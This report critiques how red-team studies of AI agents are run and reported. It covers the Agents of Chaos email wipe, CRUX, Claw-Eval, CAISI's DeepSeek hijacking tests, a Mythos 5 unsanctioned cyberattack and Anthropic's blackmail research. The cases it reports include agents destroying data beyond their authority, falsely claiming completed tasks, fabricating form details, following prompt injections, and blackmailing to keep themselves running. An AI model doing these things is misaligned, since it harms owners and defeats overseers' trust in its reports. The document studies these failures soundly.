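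Testers could describe the attackers using the categories in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The report should also say how long the attackers spent, since a weakness that takes an expert two weeks to find is a different risk from one a stranger finds in five minutes.

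The report should describe the scoring rule in detail because judges make mistakes. Ye and colleagues gave an AI judge the full record of each conversation, including every tool call, and the code of their scoring program. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that fixed rules had caught. In a joint exercise described by the UK AI Security Institute, AI judges disagreed with human annotators about the safety of agents' actions in roughly 23% of cases for one model and 28% for another.

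Repeating tests matters even when testers reduce the randomness of a model's output. Ye and colleagues set the randomness to its minimum and ran each task three times. Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash, passed 68.8% of tasks at least once but only 37.2% all three times, so its result varied between runs on nearly a third of the tasks.

### What existing guidance covers

Four sets of guidance cover parts of this list, although their authors wrote them for other kinds of study.

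*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for AI developers who publish tests of dangerous capabilities. Version 1 applies to benchmarks about chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to carry over to subjects such as cybersecurity, but they treat red-teaming as a different method.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. NIST released the draft in January 2026, took comments until 31 March, and said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still linked to the draft. This document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European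 Union. It excludes red-teaming and tests of agents or propensity, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and several other sources for the design of frameworks and sandboxes.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines for experiments that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) deals with agents directly, but from the point of view of someone investigating an incident after it has happened.

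| Guidance | What a red team could take from it | What it lacks for attacks on agents |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Exact model version, active safeguards, scoring method, number of runs, results under other conditions | Separate entries for tools, permissions, memory and who could message the agent |
| NIST, AI 800-2 | Benchmarks that fit a stated objective, and practices for running them and reporting the results | Attackers who change their approach as they go |
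| *Principles and Guidelines* | A fixed model version, and a statement of which people, tasks and systems the result should apply to | Attacks on agents, because its subject is the effect of AI on people |
| Ezell and colleagues | Activity logs, system documentation, details of the agent's tools | Attacks that failed, because the analysis begins with an incident |

A red team could combine the STREAM entries on the model and the scoring with the logs and tool descriptions that Ezell and colleagues recommend. It would still have to add who could message the agent, how long the attackers tried, and how many attempts failed.

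The International Network tells evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This advice is about other methods, but it also applies to red-teaming because red-teamers constantly adjust their attacks. A similar record would let readers tell which attempts were new ideas and which refined an earlier success.

The guidelines for randomised trials recommend assigning conditions to whole groups when participants might influence one another. The agent Doug warned another agent, Mira, about a researcher's requests, so an experiment that gave the two agents different safeguards could be misleading. It would be safer to assign conditions to whole Discord servers.

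More recent official documents do not fill most of the gaps. On 24 November, NIST released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for advanced AI, and uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they use it. The draft's subject is therefore closer to the randomised trials than to attacks on agents.

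*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is more relevant. It advises organisations that train or test agents to keep evidence of incidents and share information publicly. But it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. Following a prompt injection does not count as the main cause of a control incident.

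The email wipe might fall outside the definition of a control incident, because a non-owner who was testing the agent approved the reset. The definition usefully separates an agent that misbehaves on its own from one that obeys the wrong person, but collecting only control incidents would miss many of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*. A red-team report should say who asked for each action so that readers can decide which definitions the action meets.

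### Claw-Eval and CRUX

Testers also have to choose between a framework built for testing and a product that people use. Ye and colleagues built their own framework for Claw-Eval because products such as OpenClaw and Claude Code differ in how they present tools and retry failed actions, and change between releases. A score from inside a product would partly measure its engineering, and nobody could reproduce it after an update. In Claw-Eval, every model runs under the same code and each run starts in a fresh sandbox. Ye and colleagues also released the code and tasks.

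Using the same framework for every model makes it much easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. But a deployer who runs the same model in OpenClaw may get a different result, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safety scores showed. A shared framework also doesn't guarantee fairness, because the framework's way of calling tools may suit one model better than another. Ye and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that their framework favoured Claude models.

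In the first experiment of a project called CRUX, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*) asked an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept OpenClaw's defaults, except that they changed the prompting and shortened the polling interval, the time between the agent's checks for news. The agent submitted the app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

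The test used software that people can install and a real company's review process. The logs also recorded a detail that a pass-or-fail result would have left out: the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to make up the number. A reader who did not know about that instruction might blame the model alone.

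This was a single run, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments can't cleanly rank models. A new release of OpenClaw might change the outcome. The setup was also somewhat unusual because the agent had administrator rights and control of the screen.

Even a small departure from the defaults can affect a headline number. The run cost about $1,000, of which about $975 was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. The shorter polling interval probably raised that figure, so a reader who thought the setup was standard might overestimate the cost of publishing an app this way. During the run, the agent also began delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, and its running cost fell from $35 to $3 an hour.

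Kapoor and colleagues also report two dry runs, which they stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. The dry runs exposed faults, which they fixed before the main run. Red teams would benefit from dry runs too, since a broken email tool can make an agent seem to have poor judgement. Red teams should report any dry runs, because otherwise they could rehearse an attack until it worked and present the result as a first attempt.

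People stepped in five times during the main run, four times because of Apple's rules or a crash in OpenClaw and once because the agent couldn't find its login details. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that not counting the crash against the agent was a judgement call. They published the logs, so a reader who disagrees can reclassify the crash.

Claw-Eval's approach is better for comparing models, and CRUX's is better for learning how a product fails in use. A red team could also combine them by finding a failure in the product and replaying it with several models in a fixed framework.

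### Objections to full disclosure

Developers may worry that a detailed report would help attackers. The risk is small for an agent that exists only for a study, but a list of who can message a company's working agent and what it can access would show an intruder where to start. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Ezell and colleagues similarly separate what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep for investigators.

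Most of the list can stay public under either arrangement. Saying that non-owners could message an agent with an unrestricted command line reveals little, but publishing the exact text of an attack that still works may be dangerous. Testers can also warn the affected company first, as Kapoor and colleagues did when they told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing. The drawback of withholding details is that readers must trust the independent body's judgement. The report should at least mark what it leaves out, so that readers don't assume a missing setting was left at its default.

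Publishing a test can also spoil it for later use. Kapoor and colleagues expect future agents to come across descriptions of their experiments, and Ye and colleagues keep a private set of tasks in case developers tune models to the public ones. Red teams could leave some of their attacks unpublished for the same reason.

The thirteen items above fit on one page if the logs and configuration files go in an archive, which addresses another objection, that nobody reads long reports. McCaslin and colleagues offer developers a three-page template. An insurer might well read one page but is unlikely to read months of chat logs, and the Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance. It also asks NIST to take account of readers without technical training.

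A team can fill in every box on a short form even if its test was badly designed. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard assesses the reporting, not the quality of the test.

### Agents of Chaos against the list

Shapira and colleagues were unusually open about their setup. They published the full log of the Discord conversations, described the files that configure each agent, charted the edits to Ash's files, and named each agent's model. They also disclosed some awkward facts, including that setup often failed. People had to install missing software by hand, and when that was not enough, they used coding agents to make repairs.

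The paper is less precise about how the agents differed. Agents had administrator rights "in some cases", but the paper doesn't list which agents. Installing software by hand left Doug with a browser and Mira without one, and it may have caused other differences in the agents' tools. Without a list of each agent's permissions and tools, readers can't tell whether two agents that behaved differently could have taken the same actions. The description of the setup also omits the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and reasoning settings for both models.

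The largest gap is the missing count of attempts, which the published logs could partly fill. Someone could define an attempt, read the Discord conversations, and estimate how often attacks succeeded there. They would need to settle the definition before they started, or they might adjust it to suit the answer they expected. The count would also miss attacks by email.

### A configuration statement for the email-wiping case

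The statement below applies the list to Ash at the time of the email wipe.

| Item | Email-wiping case |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Kimi K2.5; temperature and reasoning settings not stated |
| Framework | OpenClaw, February 2026; the version depends on whether the conversation came before or after the upgrade on 10 February |
| Instructions | Text files that OpenClaw added to the model's input on every turn, and that Ash could edit |
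| Tools and permissions | Unrestricted command line and permission to change the email setup, but no tool for deleting a single message; administrator rights unclear |
| Memory | Long-term notes and daily logs from earlier conversations |
| Who could message the agent | Its owner, other researchers and other agents on Discord, and outsiders by email |
| Safeguards | An isolated virtual machine, but no restrictions on the use of tools |
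| Departures from defaults | Disputed: the researchers count the unrestricted command line as one, but OpenClaw's guide for May 2026 describes running commands without approval as the default |
| Departures from advice | People who might be hostile to one another shared the agent |
| Human interventions | Considerable help with setting up the email account |
| Attacker | A researcher who was not the owner, made the requests openly over many messages, and approved the reset twice |
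| Attempts | One success described; total unknown |
| Scoring rule | None fixed in advance; the owner checked the mailbox afterwards |
| Repetitions | None reported |

The finding should mention the missing deletion tool and the non-owner's approval, because the outcome might have been different without either. It should not say that agents "tend to" do this or that the agent destroyed the secret. A finding that stays within these limits would be:

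*In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent running Kimi K2.5, with an unrestricted command line but no tool for deleting a single email, wiped its own email setup after a non-owner asked it to delete a secret and approved the reset, but the secret remained in the mailbox.*

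## How researchers, companies and policymakers misread red-team results

People can drop a finding's limits when they repeat it, even if those limits were carefully stated. Researchers, journalists, officials and companies have all overstated results on AI agents, and in some cases the people who ran the tests did so themselves.

### From "it happened" to "it happens often"

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues) reports in its abstract that "in several cases" agents said they had finished a task when the state of the system contradicted them. Its discussion section says that agents "frequently report having accomplished goals that they have not actually achieved". The abstract's wording describes what happened in the laboratory, but "frequently" implies a rate, which would require the total number of times agents reported finishing a task, including the times they were right.

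In one of the two examples they give, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. These false statements all came from one agent that people kept writing to, so they are weak evidence about how often agents wrongly tell their owners that a job is finished.

In the paper's summary of a case in which agents carried out requests from non-owners, the researchers write that agents "complied with most non-owner requests". This may be accurate for the requests they tried, but they chose those requests and did not count them. A reader could easily mistake the sentence for an estimate of how agents treat strangers in general.

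*OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026), an Engadget article, covered the UK AI Security Institute's July incident. The institute had found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. "Spree" fairly describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 kept up a long campaign against a software project. But the headline also applies the word to OpenAI's model, which took only two unsanctioned actions, both in one of its 35 runs.

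### From one configuration to all agents

Wei and colleagues, who ran Claude Sonnet on three frameworks, cite Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* for the claim that "agent scaffolding itself modulates safety in unpredictable ways". Scaffolding here means the framework. *Agents of Chaos* tested only OpenClaw, and did not compare it with another framework or with the models on their own.

The claim's wording suggests that somebody measured a change in safety and found it hard to predict, which describes Gringras's experiment much better than *Agents of Chaos*. *Agents of Chaos* does support a more generous reading, that a framework makes new kinds of failure possible, since a model with no access to a mailbox cannot wipe its email setup. The mistake does little damage to Wei and colleagues' argument, because they cite Gringras elsewhere for the effect of frameworks and accurately describe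 *Agents of Chaos* as a set of qualitative case studies. But later researchers may copy the citation without checking it.

The claims in *Agents of Chaos* also become broader as the paper goes on, although the evidence throughout is the same six agents. Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined subtasks, while one at level 3 can also recognise that a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. They first place "the agents in our study" at level 2. They then write that "OpenClaw agents" take level 4 actions with a level 2 understanding. By the end of the discussion, they say that "today's agentic systems" lack the foundations for accountability.

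Six agents are enough to show that some current systems have these limitations, but a claim about current systems in general needs more evidence. For example, Shapira and colleagues write that current agentic systems lack a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, who else it deals with and what it owes each of them. Attacking one framework is a poor way to establish this claim about design. A researcher would need to examine how other frameworks represent their users, and a single framework that represented these roles and obligations would refute the general claim. OpenClaw's own documentation described named roles for teammates by September, although the model may not follow them.

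The researchers also say the system they tested is at an early stage of development, and argue that "even in early prototypes" agents can quickly produce security weaknesses. They may mean that agents are already capable enough to do damage. An early prototype's failures are weaker evidence about mature products, though, because early prototypes are where one would most expect faults that later versions remove.

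News coverage of the July incident generalised too. Muncaster (2026) named Anthropic and OpenAI in the article's description but not in its headline, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Two of the seven models had taken unsanctioned actions, so the headline is true if it means some frontier models, but many readers will take it to mean frontier models in general.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

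In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. One of the tests covered agent hijacking, another name for prompt injection.

The main result in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* is that agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models tested to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details in a simulated environment.

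A ratio does not show how often either group failed. Rates of 12% and 1% differ twelvefold, and so do rates of 60% and 5%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. These absolute rates are more useful to a deployer than a ratio because they show that the American models were not safe either. At 4% per attempt, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

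The trade outlet GovConExec and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) both repeated the ratio. Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, used it in the executive summary.

| Who | Wording | Change from CAISI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | "DeepSeek's most secure model" was 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | Leaves out the simulation |
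| GovConExec | Agents were 12 times more likely to be hijacked, "often sending phishing emails" | Adds a frequency and leaves out the model version |
| Remler | "DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions | Leaves out the version and the simulation, and changes "were" to "are" |
| Kaushik | "PRC models are easier to subvert" | Extends the result from one developer to China |
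| Lutnick | "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" | Extends the evaluation from one developer to every other country |

GovConExec's "often" has no basis in the release, though the 37% figure suggests it may not be far wrong. Remler's version is more serious because it appeared nine months later, in the present tense, when people could also build agents on newer DeepSeek models. Remler then argues for understanding risk "in absolute terms", but a ratio does not show absolute risk.

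Lutnick's statement is the broadest. CAISI's evaluation covered only one foreign developer, DeepSeek, so it cannot show that foreign AI in general is dangerous. A government may have other reasons to avoid foreign suppliers, such as the risk of losing access, but those do not depend on the results of a hijacking test.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, shows why nationality is a poor guide to this weakness. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The public attacks therefore contradict Kaushik's generalisation, while the tailored ones give it some support. Kaushik made it in 2025, before GLM-5.2 existed,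 but even then the evidence came from one developer.

The comparison may also reflect safeguards added to the models. In the GLM-5.2 test, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no extra safeguards, but kept the developers' safeguards on for the American models. This matches how people can use the models, but it compares deployments rather than the models alone. CAISI warned that testing the Chinese models through online services might give different results. Ticong reports that the 2025 evaluation also used locally run models, although that cannot apply to GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose developers do not release the weights. If the American models also had extra safeguards in the 2025 evaluation, those could account for part of the twelvefold gap.

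Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking result is a good reason to keep DeepSeek models out of agents that read outside material and hold sensitive permissions, but a weaker reason to ban a chatbot that only answers questions, where the main concern is who receives the user's data.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, also accuses NIST of "intentionally" blurring the different ways of running the model. DeepSeek's own app sends prompts to servers in China, but a copy running on the user's machine does not, and with a third-party host, privacy depends on that host. Hartford is right to separate these cases, but running the model locally does not prevent hijacking, because a local copy can still follow a malicious instruction in an email. Nor can the wording of a report establish that NIST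 blurred the cases intentionally.

### From behaviour to motive

People make the same leap about models. Tech Times UK's headline about the July incident, *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), implies that Mythos 5 recognised its victims as people and chose not to spare them. Järviniemi and colleagues gave a less definite account, in which Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, "when directly asked, it states doing so would harm real people", but frequently reasoned during the attacks that the people were simulated.

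The article is more careful than its headline. It explains that the researchers asked about harm in separate tests, so the model did not receive a warning and then attack in every trial. It also reports the institute's caution that the model's reasoning may have caused the attack or only justified what it was already doing. The headline's claim about continuing is well supported. In Anthropic's replays, according to Tech Times UK, Mythos 5 stopped unprompted in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack. In a separate test with added evidence that the developers were real, it stopped in 5%.

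The headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026) is accurate if "went rogue" means that the model exceeded its authority. But it misleads readers who take it to mean that the model turned against the people running the test, because the model was still trying to complete the task they had set.

Shapira and colleagues warn against this kind of reading in their paper. They use words like "believed" only as shorthand for behaviour and "make no claims about moral agency, internal experience" or legal personhood. But their ethical commentary on the email case attributes the damage partly to Ash's "virtuous self-perception" and describes Ash as acting destructively when "convinced that it was morally justified". Their main evidence is what Ash wrote, including a later post about refusing harmful requests. A simpler explanation is that the non-owner was persistent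 and Ash had no tool for deleting one message. Researchers could test the two explanations by repeating the conversation without mentioning secrecy and seeing whether Ash still wiped its email.

After Ash posted about the email incident on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting confidential information without authorisation, and called this "credential theft". The accusation repeated Ash's false claim to have deleted the message, which was still in the mailbox. The secret was also only a fictional password, and the person it belonged to had asked for the deletion.

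Accounts of Anthropic's 2025 research on "agentic misalignment" show that the choice of verb can greatly change how readers understand a result. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that researchers gave models control of an email account in simulated companies and put them under pressure. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk* adds that the models faced conflicting goals and had access to sensitive information, and that no user asked them to do harm.

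OODA Loop writes that models "could resort to blackmail", which claims only that it can happen. TechTalks writes that, under enough pressure, leading models "will choose to perform harmful actions to achieve their goals" or to keep themselves running. That wording claims a general tendency and gives two possible motives. The rate of blackmail in each scenario would show how far "will" is justified, especially in runs where the model treated the scenario as real. A tester could separate the motives by removing the threat to the model while keeping the conflict over its task, and then doing the reverse. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments but still advised caution with agents that have a lot of autonomy and access.

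### From a clean test to a safe model

Wei and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action in their tests. They call this a "hard boundary", which suggests that the model will not cross it, but their evidence does not support a claim that strong.

The 120 cases cover five types of harmful action. If they are split evenly, each type has 24, and no successful attacks in 24 independent cases gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the success rate per case. Each case is scored by the majority outcome of three runs, so an attack that works only once counts as a failure. If every run has the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least two successes in three is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Setting this to 12% gives a *p* of about 21%. A model that took the harmful action in a fifth of runs could therefore still have a perfect score on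 that type.

A zero success rate for one type of harm is also weak evidence about other types. Attacks designed to extract data succeeded against the same model 65% of the time. A company that read "hard boundary" as a reason to trust Sonnet with confidential files would be making a serious mistake.

CAISI's wording about GLM-5.2 is a better example. After the model withstood every public attack, CAISI called it "probably more robust" than other open-weight models and also reported that it did worse against tailored attacks. In earlier work on hijacking, CAISI had warned that red-teaming can reveal new weaknesses even after a system has been strengthened against known attacks.

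### From a bad setup to a blameless model

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to TechTarget, the Financial Times broke the story two months later, citing anonymous company sources. One said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon replied that the outage was "the result of user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and denied that there had been a second outage. In an emailed comment reproduced on longform.social, it added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which it called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

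The permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose to, if the anonymous source is right that it did. Amazon argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* replies that an AI agent made this error, even though a person could have.

Gizmodo's reply is a good objection to the "not AI" claim, but it doesn't show that Kiro was more dangerous than an engineer. That would require a comparison. Amazon could restore the environment as it was, give the same task and permissions to Kiro and to engineers working without it, and count how often each tried to delete everything.

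Kiro requests authorisation by default. If it did so before deleting the environment, a person approved the deletion, and the user bears more of the responsibility. If somebody had turned the request off, or it did not cover this action, the product's design matters more. A record of the approvals would help to show which of these happened.

Some coverage gave Amazon's account of the outage more authority than it deserved. CRN headlined its article *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, although the article itself describes Amazon's statement as a denial. Amazon knows more about the outage than outsiders do, but it sells Kiro and so has a commercial interest in the tool not being blamed.

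The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) handled a similar question better after its July incident, by taking responsibility for its setup while still asking why the models misused it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's August report as accepting that "to some degree" its design choices and configurations "enabled the behaviour". In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and then investigated how the models' own failures had contributed.

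### When one finding justifies precaution

Researchers, companies and policymakers can correct these errors without waiting for perfect evidence. Shapira and colleagues call their study an "early-warning analysis" and argue that safety testing should accompany agents from the start. A good estimate of a failure rate takes time, and before it is ready, developers may have replaced the model and owners may have suffered the losses that the researchers warned about.

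Whether to act depends on what a precaution costs as well as on how likely the failure is. Let *p* be the chance that a failure will occur in a particular deployment over the next year, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* the cost of the precaution. On average, the precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a wiped email setup would cost an owner $5,000. Requiring approval for destructive commands removes 80% of the risk and costs $100 a year in lost time, so the owner should require it if *p* is above 2.5%. Giving up the agent removes all the risk but loses $4,000 worth of useful work, so considered on its own it makes sense only if *p* is above 80%.

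The email case in *Agents of Chaos* does not provide a value for *p*. An owner whose agent has similar permissions and accepts messages from strangers could reasonably estimate *p* at above 2.5%, but nothing in the study would justify an estimate above 80%. The same finding can therefore justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. If an agent accepts messages only from its owner, *p* may be too low for this case to justify even the cheap precaution.

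When the possible loss is very large, even a small probability *p* is enough to justify acting. This is the best argument for acting on a single finding about a serious cyberattack, but taken alone it would also justify acting on every unlikely disaster people can imagine. A documented failure helps by showing that one route to disaster works under known conditions. Officials can then ask how many real deployments share those conditions, and choose a measure that blocks that route.

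The calculation above would leave many agents unrestricted, because it depends on the deployment and the cost of the measure. This weakens the objection that red teams break almost every agent they test, so restricting whatever has failed would restrict everything. The objection is a good one against treating any failure as grounds for a ban.

Acting early also risks fixing the wrong thing. If the cause is uncertain, the safest choice is often a measure that works whichever component was at fault. After the Kiro outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to its live systems. That should catch some bad decisions by an agent or an engineer, so it was sensible even though Amazon's explanation was incomplete. Replacing one model with another is less reliable, because the new model may fail in the same setup.

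Governments can also choose measures that improve the evidence. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that, under the recommendations, officials would consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The recommendations do not yet create a duty to report. Such a duty would probably cost much less than a ban and would reveal more failures, but officials would also need data on how much people use agents in order to calculate failure rates.

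Remler wants the US Commerce Department to publish national security assessments of advanced Chinese AI systems within 72 hours of their release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release. Three days may be enough to run a fixed set of known attacks, but a search for tailored ones could take longer, and the two methods gave noticeably different impressions of GLM-5.2. A quick assessment could still help officials decide on temporary restrictions if it lists the tests still to be run and the officials set a date to review their decision.
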